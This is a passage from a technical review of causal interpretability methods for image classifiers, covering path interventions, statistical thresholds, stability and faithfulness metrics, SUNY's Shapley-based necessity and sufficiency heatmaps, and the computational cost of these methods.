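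In lower layers the signal goes through non-linear functions, so the outcome is not guaranteed and the experiment is more informative. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push a network's internal activations off-distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others activate pathways that are normally dormant. Halving the weights along a path disturbs the network less than cutting them, so if both select the same nodes, the graph is less likely to be a product of the disturbance.

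The paper describes varying $\beta$ across the runs, but not the photographs. Two studies from 2026 suggest that changing the photographs matters more. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits, small sets of connections that preserve a behaviour on their own. Its method, Vi-CD, intervenes on the connections of vision transformers one at a time, whereas Ahmad and colleagues cut a node's selected connections together. Vi-CD replaces a connection's signal with the one from a copy of the photograph in which software has painted over the object, rather than setting the signal to zero. If the class score barely changes, it discards the connection.

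In a transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD found circuits that used fewer than 10 percent of the connections and kept almost all of the accuracy on a class. But circuits found for the same class from different samples of photographs had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.6 to 0.8. This is the number of connections the two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 75, their similarity is 75/125, or 0.6. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job. If they are right, a circuit found for a class is one of many that would be adequate.

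Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, report the same sensitivity to the choice of examples and offer a way to reduce it, which they tested on convolutional and other networks. They repeat the search for a circuit 1,000 times, each time leaving out a random selection of the images (60 percent on average), and keep only the channels selected in more than 95 percent of the runs. They prove that, with 99.9 percent confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one image would not change which channels are kept. On ResNet-101, the circuits with the highest class accuracy used 34 percent of the channels on average, compared with 70 percent without this filtering. The procedure works with any method for finding circuits, so one could apply it to path interventions. That would test the graphs of Ahmad and colleagues more severely than varying $\beta$ does.

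### The 5 percent threshold

ResNet18 has about 3,900 channels in its main convolutional layers. If none of them had an effect, testing each one at the 5 percent level would still mark about 195 as significant, with roughly half labeled critical and half labeled harmful. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

According to the supplement, the test controls false positives by considering the mean and variance "over all possible changes in one subgraph." But the supplement mentions no correction for multiple tests, and a 5 percent threshold limits only the risk of a false positive at each node, not the total number of false positives.

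By a rough calculation, chance alone could account for nearly a third of the channels on ResNet18's critical list. In a later experiment, masking half of the critical neurons removed at most 3.8 percent of a network's neurons on average, so critical neurons make up at most about 7.6 percent, or fewer than 300 channels in ResNet18. If most of the other channels have no effect, chance would add about 90 false ones to the list. These would mostly have small measured effects and rank near the bottom, so they would do little harm in an experiment that removes the top of the ranking, but the heatmap formula gives them full weight.

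The opposite problem arises with many photographs, because hardly any connection in a trained network has an average effect of exactly zero. An average effect of −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a $t$ of −1 on 100 photographs and −3.2 on 1,000, so the same negligible node counts as neutral with 100 photographs and critical with 1,000. Cirillo and colleagues list the sensitivity of circuits to thresholds and input data among the field's open problems.

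*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different check, running the same analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis was uncorrected. The check would be useful here because path interventions would find critical nodes in a random network too. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so cutting a positive weight in the last hidden layer can never raise the class score, whether or not the network is trained. A node with such a weight passes the test if it is active on enough photographs. Comparing the trained network's graph with graphs from random networks would show how much of it reflects training.

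Redundancy can also hide important nodes, as it can with Ablation-CAM. If an ear detector and a muzzle detector can each replace the other, both are classified as neutral. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues more generally that ablation can understate a component's role, and cites measurements on nine models in which dormant backups distorted importance scores.

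Working from the top down makes such a mistake worse. The method tests only paths that lead to critical nodes, so once it has missed both the ear and muzzle detectors, it never cuts the connections that feed them. An edge filter that matters only through them is then left out of the graph too.

### Stability and the Lipschitz estimate

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations. They added slight noise to a handwritten digit, which changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001, and found that the heatmaps from several common methods changed visibly. To measure this, they introduced a local Lipschitz estimate. If $s(x)$ is the heatmap for image $x$, it is

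$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert s(x) - s(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

where the bars denote the ordinary (Euclidean) distance. If a noisy copy is at a distance of 2 from the image and its heatmap is at a distance of 6 from the original heatmap, the ratio is 3. The estimate is the largest ratio in the neighbourhood, so lower values mean more stable explanations. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), the same researchers use the values only to compare methods, because what counts as stable enough depends on the application.

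Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser to search for the worst nearby image, trying up to 200 images for most methods. Ahmad and colleagues instead took the largest ratio over ten random noisy copies, with the noise's mean and strength both set to 0.1. Random noise can easily miss the worst case, so these values are lower bounds.

Ahmad and colleagues compared their heatmaps with those of seven other methods on LeNet and on a ResNet18 tuned for CIFAR10, and with those of eight on ImageNet, using four networks and ten classes. The other methods were mostly gradient-based, but they also included the sliding square on the smaller datasets and RISE on ImageNet. The paper shows the results in bar charts, without a table. They report that their method was the most stable in every experiment, by a significant margin.

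Much of this advantage may come from computing one graph per class in advance and reusing it for every image, which keeps the selection of nodes fixed when noise is added. The heatmap then changes only as much as the feature maps do. A gradient-based method recomputes its gradients for each noisy copy of the image, and these can jump when a ReLU switches on or off. RISE adds sampling noise if it draws new masks for each copy.

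A heatmap can also easily get a low estimate without explaining anything. One that always highlights the centre of the image scores zero, the best possible score. Dividing a heatmap by ten also divides its estimate by ten, and the paper does not report whether all the heatmaps had the same scale.

Two further comparisons would show whether the causal analysis contributes to the stability. The first would use heatmaps from an equal number of randomly chosen channels in the same layer. If those are just as stable, the choice of critical nodes doesn't explain the stability. The second would use CAM methods, which also produce coarse heatmaps from the last convolutional layer. Ahmad and colleagues didn't include Grad-CAM or any gradient-free CAM method, so their results don't show whether path interventions are more stable than Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM.

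### IROF

Ahmad and colleagues measure faithfulness with iterative removal of features (IROF), which Rieger and Hansen (2020) introduced in *IROF*. It works like the deletion metric but removes whole superpixels, ranked by their average brightness in the heatmap, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and losing one rarely matters. IROF fills each removed superpixel with a mean colour and plots the class probability as a fraction of its original value. The score is the area above the curve instead of below it, averaged over images, so higher is better. If the fraction falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0 as three superpixels are removed, the area under the curve is 0.4 of the total and the area above it is 0.6.

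On LeNet and CIFAR10, the path-intervention heatmaps scored higher than those from every other method except excitation backprop, which did about as well. On ImageNet, Ahmad and colleagues describe all the methods, including their own, as comparable. The results on this dataset, the largest, therefore clearly support only the stability half of the abstract's claim of "more stable and faithful explanations". The black-box method RISE was about as faithful by this measure.

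Similar scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Rieger and Hansen included two baselines that do not use the network, a random ranking and an edge detector. On ImageNet, every method beat the random ranking, and all but LIME beat the edge detector. On photographs of skin lesions, the edge detector scored 30.3, below Grad-CAM (35.2) but above integrated gradients (29.2), a plain gradient map (25.7), LIME (23.2) and the random ranking (19.2). Ahmad and colleagues report no such baselines, so it is unclear how close an edge detector would have come to the shared score on ImageNet.

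They also infer from the IROF scores that ConvNeXt is more trustworthy than the other networks. But every explanation method scores high on a network that loses confidence quickly under any masking, and Rieger and Hansen found that higher scores were associated with lower accuracy.

### Masking the critical neurons

A more direct test of the graph is to remove its nodes. Ahmad and colleagues ranked the critical neurons of each class by their effects, masked a growing share of them in every layer, and measured accuracy on new photographs of that class. Average accuracy over ten ImageNet classes fell sharply in all four networks with less than 20 percent of the critical neurons masked. It fell most steeply in the smaller networks, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

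This is good evidence that the ranking finds neurons the network needs, especially because the masked neurons were a small part of the network. But the paper does not report the effect of masking an equal number of random neurons. Removing parts of every layer at once can make errors build up, so random removal might do considerable damage too.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes this control for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, but chooses the filters differently. On 100 correctly classified images per class, zeroing the eight filters most associated with the class lowered accuracy from 100 to 61.7 percent, while zeroing eight random filters lowered it by 3.6 points. The gap varied between classes and was 4.7 points for "deer". This makes it plausible that the critical neurons of Ahmad and colleagues would also have a larger effect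 than random ones, but the size of the difference is unknown.

Accuracy on other classes is also missing. If masking the "husky" neurons also ruins the recognition of goldfish, those neurons are important to the network in general and explain little about how it recognizes huskies. The LeNet graphs give reason to expect this in early layers, where different classes share filters. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes a suitable test on a vision transformer. The test removes the components most closely linked to one class and measures specificity as the difference between the performance lost on that class and on another class chosen at random.

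### Masking the harmful neurons

Removing harmful nodes raises the class score, so Ahmad and colleagues also suggest repairing a network by setting these nodes to zero or cutting their connections to critical nodes. The 2023 preprint describes this as blocking paths while the network is in use, without retraining. The researchers tested it on all ten digits with LeNet and on ten animal classes with the four ImageNet networks. They plot accuracy against the share of harmful nodes masked, but give no figures in the text, and conclude that masking improves predictions for the class and corrects wrong ones.

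The test measures accuracy only on photographs of the class being repaired. Adding 1,000 points to the "husky" score on every photograph would therefore count as repairing the husky class, even though the network would then label every photograph a husky. Masking nodes that lower the "husky" score also raises it, though far less crudely. A repair should leave accuracy on the other classes intact, and the paper does not report that accuracy.

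The samples are also small. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, and Ahmad and colleagues used part of it to find the graphs. Each test photograph therefore accounts for more than two percentage points of its class's accuracy.

Such one-class gains can be large. When Anani and colleagues kept only the certified circuit for a class in ResNet-101 and set the other channels to zero, average accuracy on photographs of that class rose from 78 to 95 percent. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, it rose from 7 to 94 percent. Choosing the circuit requires knowing the right label, so these figures do not describe a better classifier. They show that the circuit is sufficient for the label, but not how often it would assign the same label to photographs of other classes.

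Żukowska and colleagues provide a more convincing repair. They worked with OpenCLIP, a transformer that matches images to text labels and that a wrong label written on the picture can mislead. They found the connections that carry the effect of the writing, then subtracted at those points the part of the signal that distinguishes pictures with writing from the same pictures without it. With large lettering, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1 to 2.8 percent, while accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 percent. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. With writing on a frame around the picture, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.5 to 3.1 percent, but accuracy on unaltered photographs dropped from 57.1 to 49.9 percent.

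## Image regions and filters compared in one method: SUNY

RISE and CexCNN can get different scores because RISE masks the image and CexCNN removes filters, or because they turn measured effects into a heatmap in different ways. SUNY, a framework by Xuan and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of the intervention by running one procedure in two variants. SUNY-feature masks regions of the image, and SUNY-filter sets filters' weights to zero. Both use the same layer, feature maps and formulas.

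### Necessity and sufficiency as numbers

SUNY treats each filter in a layer, or the image region where that filter responds, as a possible cause of the classification. Let $F$ be the set of all these causes, $P_c$ the probability of class $c$ with everything in place, and $P_c(A)$ the probability when only the causes in $A$ remain. The necessity and sufficiency of a set $A$ are

$$E_N(A) = \frac{P_c - P_c(F \setminus A)}{P_c}, \qquad E_S(A) = \frac{P_c(A)}{P_c}$$

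where $F \setminus A$ means everything except $A$. Suppose the probability of "husky" is 0.8. If it falls to 0.6 without a certain filter, and is 0.4 when that filter is the only one left, the filter has a necessity of 0.25 and a sufficiency of 0.5.

Measuring each filter on its own isn't enough, because filters can back each other up. Take a network with three feature maps and the score

$$y = \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2) + 0.3\,a_3$$

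where every map has the value 1, so $y = 1.3$. Maps 1 and 2 might be an ear detector and a muzzle detector, either of which is enough for the first point.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when removed alone | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score when kept alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Removing one map at a time credits only map 3, which accounts for 0.3 of the 1.3 points. Keeping one map at a time also credits maps 1 and 2, but it counts their shared point twice, so the total comes to 2.3.

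The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, gives the shared point to the two maps in equal parts. Switch all the maps off, turn them on one by one in a random order, and record how much the score rises when map $i$ comes on. The Shapley value of map $i$ is its average rise over all possible orders. Map 1 adds a full point if it comes on before map 2 and nothing if it comes on after, so its value is 0.5. For $n$ maps and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each set of maps, the formula is

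$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the maps in $A$ come before $i$.

Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, list four conditions and note that only this division satisfies all four. The values add up to the total. Two members that contribute equally to every group get the same value, and a member that never contributes gets zero. If two games are added together, so are their values.

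### The algorithm

The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters, so the formula would need $2^{511}$ terms for each of them. SUNY therefore computes Shapley values only for a preselected group of filters or regions, and estimates them from a sample:

1. Run the network on the photograph and store the feature maps of the chosen layer.
2. Measure the necessity and the sufficiency of each cause on its own. SUNY-feature enlarges the feature map and rescales it into a mask $M$, as Score-CAM does. It removes the region with $I \odot (1-M)$ and keeps it with $I \odot M$. SUNY-filter removes a filter by zeroing its weights and keeps it by zeroing all the others in the layer.
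3. Put the causes with the highest necessity in a set $F_N$ and those with the highest sufficiency in a set $F_S$.
4. Estimate the Shapley value of each member of $F_N$ with $v = E_N$, and of each member of $F_S$ with $v = E_S$. Causes outside the set get zero.
5. Add up the feature maps, weighted by their necessity values, and apply a ReLU. Enlarge the result and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Do the same with the sufficiency values.

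SUNY produces two heatmaps and overlays them using a two-dimensional colour scale, with necessity on one axis and sufficiency on the other. Xuan and colleagues describe the preselection as a way to save computation, but it is also the only reason SUNY-filter's two heatmaps differ.

### Why the full set would give one heatmap

For filters, removing $A$ is the same experiment as keeping everything except $A$. Since keeping all the filters leaves the network intact, $E_S(F) = 1$ and

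$$E_N(A) = E_S(F) - E_S(F \setminus A)$$

In game theory, this makes $E_N$ the dual of $E_S$, and Herin and colleagues cite the result that a game and its dual have the same Shapley values. The proof takes only a few lines. Pick any order of the filters, and let $A$ be the filters before $i$ and $B$ the filters after it. When filter $i$ joins $A$, necessity rises by

$$E_N(A \cup \{i\}) - E_N(A) = E_S(B \cup \{i\}) - E_S(B)$$

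The right-hand side is the rise in sufficiency when $i$ joins $B$, as happens when the order is reversed. Every order has exactly one reverse, so the two averages over all orders are equal. If SUNY-filter computed exact Shapley values over all the filters in the layer, its necessity and sufficiency heatmaps would be identical.

Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, describes the same property in a voting index based on the Shapley value. A voter has the same power whether the index measures the ability to pass proposals or to block them. In a committee of two, for example, each member has half the power whether one vote is enough to pass a proposal or both are needed.

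The same happens with feature maps. If the network requires both the ears and the muzzle, the score becomes $\max(0,\, a_1 + a_2 - 1) + 0.3\,a_3$. Removing map 1 now lowers the score by 1, and keeping only map 1 gives a score of 0, the reverse of the earlier network. The Shapley values are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. They correct the credit that single ablation misassigns, but they don't distinguish parts that can replace each other from parts that only work together.

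### What the preselection changes

SUNY-filter can still distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the full set. In the network where either map is enough, the three maps have individual necessities of 0, 0 and 0.23 after dividing by 1.3. If SUNY-filter keeps only the highest, $F_N$ contains map 3, and maps 1 and 2 get zero. The sufficiencies are 0.77, 0.77 and 0.23. If SUNY-filter keeps the top two, $F_S$ contains maps 1 and 2, which get 0.38 each. The necessity heatmap then shows only map 3, and the sufficiency heatmap shows only maps 1 and 2.

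A reader could correctly conclude from this pair that maps 1 and 2 are redundant. But the necessity heatmap can miss the same maps as single ablation, because $F_N$ contains only maps selected by single ablation. The Shapley value can't restore a map that the preselection dropped. How often this happens depends on the size of the preselected sets, and Xuan and colleagues say only that they retain the causes with higher values.

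SUNY-filter also treats the filters outside each set differently. It keeps those outside $F_N$ on when computing necessity values and those outside $F_S$ off when computing sufficiency values, so the values could differ even if $F_N$ and $F_S$ contained the same filters. In the three-map network, if both sets contain maps 1 and 3, map 1 gets a necessity value of 0, because map 2 stays on and can replace it, and a sufficiency value of 0.77, because map 2 is off.

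The background also matters for misleading cues. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, study features that lower a class's activation score in the complete image but may raise it when little else is visible. In their controlled experiment, a red marker appears on all the dog pictures in the training set and on some of the cat pictures, so it can lower the cat score. Suppose a marker changes the cat score by +0.6 on a blank background, by an average of +0.2 when one of two other regions is visible, and by −0.2 when both are. Its Shapley value is the average of these three changes, +0.2, even though the marker lowers the cat score in the complete image.

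Nagarajan and colleagues compare this with the least core, another way of dividing a score. Every group of features must get at least the score it reaches alone, minus a tolerance that is the same for all groups and as small as possible. If a picture scores 5 for "cat" without the marker and 4.8 with it, and the tolerance is 0.1, the other regions must get at least 4.9, which leaves the marker with −0.1 or less. In their experiments, Shapley values often gave such features more credit than the least core did.

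SUNY's two backgrounds have an effect related to that of the least core, though SUNY doesn't use the least core itself. If the preselected sets are small, SUNY computes necessity values from nearly complete networks or images, and sufficiency values from nearly empty ones. A cue like the marker could therefore appear on the sufficiency heatmap but not on the necessity heatmap.

### Regions that overlap

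The duality argument doesn't carry over to SUNY-feature, because when regions overlap, removing one is not the same as keeping all the others. Suppose two filters both respond to a husky's muzzle, so the muzzle lies in both their regions. Removing the first filter's region darkens the muzzle, while keeping the second's leaves it visible. The published algorithm defines the mask for a single feature map but doesn't specify how to merge the masks of several.

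SUNY-feature and SUNY-filter can therefore give different results when filters are redundant. If twenty filters respond to the muzzle and any one of them is enough, SUNY-filter rates each filter as unnecessary on its own, but SUNY-feature rates the muzzle as necessary because darkening it affects all twenty at once.

SUNY-feature and SUNY-filter also disagree about the two fur filters that connect to "husky" with weights of 2 and 0. SUNY-feature, like Score-CAM, gives both filters equal credit if their maps have the same shape, while SUNY-filter, like Ablation-CAM, gives the unconnected filter zero. Herin and colleagues describe a similar error in statistics, where an input that a model does not use can get a positive Shapley value if it is correlated with one that the model uses. For a model that returns its first input, the share of a second input with correlation $\rho$ is $\rho^2/2$,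 or 32 percent when $\rho = 0.8$. The error occurs because those Shapley values depend on how well a set of inputs predicts the output in observed data, and SUNY-filter avoids it by intervening instead.

### Gulls, sleds and kingfishers

The two heatmaps can highlight different parts of the same photograph. In an example from Xuan and colleagues, the lower wing of a gull was necessary and the head was sufficient. For a picture that VGG16 labelled "dog sled", the sled was necessary and the dogs were sufficient.

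Taken literally, the result for the sled is odd, because hiding the sled leaves the dogs in view, and they alone should be enough for the label. If revealing more of a photograph never lowered the score, and the dogs alone preserved 80 percent of the probability, hiding the sled could lower it by at most 20 percent. However, image classifiers can break the corresponding rule for labels, as in Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example, so the sled's necessity may be large.

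The effect of removing a highlighted region may also be small. Because SUNY rescales each heatmap separately to make its brightest point 1, the most necessary region looks fully necessary even if removing it lowers the probability by only 5 percent. The values of $E_N$ and $E_S$ for the highlighted regions would show how large the effects are, but the heatmaps don't include them.

The most informative examples are the network's mistakes. In one, a VGG16 trained to recognise bird species misclassified a belted kingfisher as a ringed kingfisher. On photographs of both species, the sufficiency heatmaps highlighted the head and neck, which the species share. The necessity heatmaps highlighted the belly, which was belted in pictures the network labelled "belted kingfisher" and red in those it labelled "ringed kingfisher". The misclassified bird had a red belly. Xuan and colleagues conclude that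 the shared features led the network to the right family and the belly led it to the wrong species. The explanation is plausible, but they give only a handful of such examples. Recolouring the belly would be an easy way to test it.

### Regions against filters

Xuan and colleagues tested both variants against seven other methods on the validation photographs of ImageNet and CUB-200-2011, a collection of 200 bird species. They used only photographs that the network classified correctly. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better, for VGG16, ResNet50 and Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet.

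| Method | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | Birds, VGG16 | Birds, Inception-v3 | Birds, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNY, regions | 0.5462 | 0.5388 | 0.5665 | 0.7073 | 0.6519 | 0.6083 |
| SUNY, filters | 0.5370 | 0.5312 | 0.5532 | 0.7012 | 0.6480 | 0.5931 |
| Score-CAM | 0.5312 | 0.5219 | 0.3898 | 0.7033 | 0.6424 | 0.5355 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5015 | 0.5291 | 0.5093 | 0.7059 | 0.6360 | 0.5522 |
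| RISE | 0.5003 | 0.5040 | 0.5629 | 0.7023 | 0.6314 | 0.5996 |
| CexCNN | 0.4864 | 0.5188 | 0.4557 | 0.6760 | 0.6267 | 0.5159 |

Masking regions did better than zeroing filters in all six columns, and also on insertion and deletion separately. The gaps are small, between 0.004 and 0.015, but they are probably not sampling noise, because they all have the same sign and come from thousands of photographs.

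The gap is widest on ResNet50 for both datasets, which could be partly due to how SUNY-filter removes a filter. In ResNet50, zeroing the weights of a filter in the last convolutional layer leaves a constant from batch normalisation and the shortcut's input, so the channel is still active. Standard VGG16 has neither batch normalisation nor shortcuts. The published algorithm specifies only that the weights are set to zero.

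The scores contradict the claim in the longer 2024 version of the paper that both SUNY variants outperform the other methods on deletion, insertion and their difference in every case except VGG16 on birds. On ImageNet with ResNet50, RISE has the best deletion score, 0.1303 against 0.1323 for SUNY's regions and 0.1425 for its filters. With ResNet50, RISE also beats the filter variant on the combined score on both datasets. In the shorter version, published at a 2024 workshop, Xuan and colleagues leave out the filter variant and accurately say that SUNY equals or exceeds the other methods "in most comparisons".

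CexCNN also removes filters, so it differs from SUNY-filter mainly in how it assigns credit. SUNY-filter does better in every column, by 0.05 on ImageNet with VGG16 and by almost 0.10 with ResNet50. This is consistent with Xuan and colleagues' objection that responsibility counts causes and ignores the size of their effects. However, SUNY-filter also measures sufficiency, which CexCNN doesn't, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes to the improvement.

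### Which half does the work

The workshop version includes results for each of SUNY-feature's two heatmaps alone. These are the figures for ImageNet.

| Heatmap | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity only | 0.1057 | 0.6038 | 0.1374 | 0.6552 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.1144 | 0.6389 | 0.2220 | 0.6922 |
| Both | 0.1005 | 0.6468 | 0.1323 | 0.6988 |

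The necessity heatmap does better on deletion and the sufficiency heatmap on insertion, here and in the other four combinations of network and dataset. This is expected, because deletion mainly measures necessity and insertion mainly measures sufficiency. More surprisingly, the two heatmaps combined beat the necessity heatmap on deletion and the sufficiency heatmap on insertion every time. Both scores need a single ranking of the pixels, but the paper doesn't explain how it merges the heatmaps to get one.

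SUNY's sufficiency heatmap alone is similar to Score-CAM, which also keeps one region at a time but doesn't use Shapley values. On ImageNet, the heatmap's combined score with VGG16 was 0.5245, slightly below Score-CAM's 0.5312, and the two were practically equal with Inception-v3. The heatmap was clearly better only with ResNet50, at 0.4702 against 0.3898. So for VGG16 and Inception-v3, most of SUNY's lead over Score-CAM comes from adding necessity, and little comes from the Shapley values.

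In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) support using both kinds of explanation. They argue that either kind alone can miss features that matter to a model, and they propose a measure that covers the whole range from sufficiency to necessity.

There is a further reason to doubt that the Shapley values matter much to these scores. In the 2023 version of the paper, Xuan and colleagues used a different formula. They divided the effect of each group of causes equally among its members and added up the shares:

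$$R_N(i) = \sum_{A} \frac{E_N(A \cup \{i\})}{|A| + 1}$$

This formula gives a positive score to causes that have no effect. Suppose a layer contains only the two fur filters, and removing the connected one takes away the whole probability. The connected filter gets 1 for its own effect plus 0.5, half of the pair's effect, for a total of 1.5. The unconnected filter gets 0 for its own effect plus the same 0.5, for a total of 0.5. Their Shapley values are 1 and 0, respectively.

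The 2024 version replaced equal shares with Shapley values, yet every SUNY score for VGG16 and Inception-v3 stayed the same to the last published digit. Two such different formulas are unlikely to produce identical results on tens of thousands of photographs, so it is unclear which one produced these scores. The results for ResNet50 appeared only in 2024.

### Where the filters lead

The order of the two variants reverses on localisation, the percentage of the heatmap's brightness inside the object's bounding box.

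| Method | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | Birds, VGG16 | Birds, Inception-v3 | Birds, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUNY, filters | 65.63 | 67.02 | 68.64 | 51.74 | 42.03 | 49.74 |
| SUNY, regions | 65.61 | 66.71 | 68.02 | 49.97 | 41.96 | 43.21 |
| Score-CAM | 64.25 | 65.94 | 66.72 | 49.68 | 40.67 | 47.42 |
| CexCNN | 65.24 | 66.33 | 57.39 | 37.13 | 41.38 | 41.22 |
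| RISE | 58.93 | 59.26 | 59.48 | 37.28 | 34.74 | 36.32 |

The filter variant leads in all six columns, though by only 0.02 points on ImageNet with VGG16. Its largest lead over the region variant is 6.5 points, for birds with ResNet50. Score-CAM also beats the region variant in that column, contrary to the claim in the paper's text that SUNY's variants take the first two places.

Insertion and deletion mask the image, as SUNY-feature does when it computes its weights, while localisation involves no masking. SUNY-feature's lead on insertion and deletion may therefore come partly from this resemblance. But the filter variant's lead on localisation doesn't show that it is more faithful, because a network may depend on things outside the box. The two kinds of score can also rank a method very differently. On ImageNet with ResNet50, Score-CAM had the worst combined insertion and deletion score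 of all nine methods but the best localisation of any method except SUNY.

Xuan and colleagues also tested the heatmaps with an attack that added random noise to the highlighted part of each photograph. The score was the share of photographs whose label changed, divided by the average share of the image that was highlighted. On ImageNet with VGG16, the region variant scored 2.05, the filter variant 1.66 and CexCNN 1.63. The region variant also scored higher than the filter variant in the other five cases. Dividing by the highlighted area favours small heatmaps. A heatmap that covers 10 percent of the image scores 2 if the noise changes 20 percent of the labels, while one that covers 40 percent scores 1.5 if the noise changes 60 percent. Like insertion and deletion, the attack changes the image and not the filters.

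All of these scores measure SUNY-filter's heatmap, although the method's direct output is a value for each filter. Like an Ablation-CAM heatmap, this heatmap can contain false attributions even if the filter values are right. One could test the values directly by zeroing the ten filters that each variant ranks highest and comparing how much the probability falls. SUNY-feature might well do worse on this test, since it can't distinguish a filter that the network uses from one that merely responds in the same place. Xuan and colleagues come closest to using the filter values directly in their appendix. There they use automatically generated descriptions of what each filter detects and list the most necessary and most sufficient filters for individual photographs, but they present these lists as examples and don't score them.

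## Cost in computation and access

To explain a photograph, Grad-CAM needs one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network) and part of a backward pass (which computes the gradients). Gradient-free methods replace the backward pass with more forward passes, usually hundreds or thousands. Interventions on weights can take far more passes, but their results apply to a whole class, so the computation per photograph falls as more photographs are explained.

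### Passes per photograph

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Extent of each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus part of a backward pass | 1, plus part of a backward pass | whole network |
| Score-CAM | 513 | 2,049 | whole network |
| Ablation-CAM | 513 | 2,049 | after the first, only the layers that follow the ablated map |
| RISE | 4,000 | 8,000 | whole network |

Petsiuk and colleagues chose the numbers of masks for RISE by trial and call the method "heavy in computation". These numbers are still in use. For example, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs RISE with 4,000 masks.

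Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM each need one pass to obtain the feature maps and one more per channel. Score-CAM changes the input image, so every layer has to run again for each channel. Ablation-CAM changes the last feature maps, so only the layers after them have to run again. In VGG16, these are three fully connected layers that account for about 0.8 percent of the network's multiplications, so all 512 shortened passes take about as much arithmetic as four full ones. In ResNet50, only average pooling and one linear layer follow, so the drop in score from removing channel $k$ is $w_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k$, which needs no further passes. Software that reruns the whole network for each channel loses this advantage.

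SUNY's count depends on its settings. If the layer has $K$ filters, the preselected sets are $F_N$ and $F_S$, and SUNY samples $m$ random orders for each member, the number of passes is about

$$1 + 2K + 2m\,\big(|F_N| + |F_S|\big)$$

The term $2K$ counts one pass with each cause removed and one with only that cause kept. Each sampled order then takes two passes for each set member, one with that cause and one without it. Assuming 512 filters, 50 members in each set and 20 orders, the total is 5,025 passes. The filter variant can start each pass at the chosen layer, while the region variant has to run the whole network.

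ReX's bound of $2^s nN$ passes, which *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also gives, comes to 16 million for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and 20 starting splits. The actual number should be much lower, because ReX refines only the rectangles that matter. If one rectangle is enough for the label at every level, seven splits reduce 50,176 pixels to rectangles of about three pixels. With 14 passes per split and 20 starts, the search takes 1,960 passes, fewer than RISE needs. Restoring the pixels afterwards could add about 1,650 passes if ReX checked the label after every pixel and the explanation covered 3.3 percent of the image, the average for ResNet50. Labels that need several rectangles together take longer.

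### Measured running times

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) reports timings for two of these methods on VGG16 with an NVIDIA Titan Xp graphics card. Grad-CAM took 0.021 seconds per image. Ablation-CAM took 0.735 seconds, 35 times as long, although it needs 512 times as many passes. Each ablation took 1.4 milliseconds on average, which suggests that the software shortened the passes, processed many at once, or both.

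*Cluster-CAM* reports times on an RTX 3070 for a layer with 256 channels. Grad-CAM took 0.078, Ablation-CAM 2.206 and Score-CAM 4.647, presumably in seconds. Score-CAM took about twice as long as Ablation-CAM for the same number of passes, which is expected if only Score-CAM runs the whole network on each pass.

RISE is slower still. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) measured 8.427 seconds per RISE explanation of ResNet50 on a Quadro RTX 8000, against 0.127 seconds for Grad-CAM++. Their own black-box method ran 1,536 passes in 1.668 seconds, or about 1.1 milliseconds per pass. Eight seconds is tolerable for one photograph, but explaining ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with RISE would take almost five days.

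Larger networks need more computation for every pass. For YOLOv4, which locates and names objects, a version of RISE with 5,000 masks took 155 seconds per image on an RTX 3080.

The number of passes is also a poor measure of how well they run in parallel. RISE's masks are independent, so a graphics card can process them in large batches. ReX has to finish one split before it can select the next rectangle to split, although its 20 starts can run in parallel.

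### One search per class

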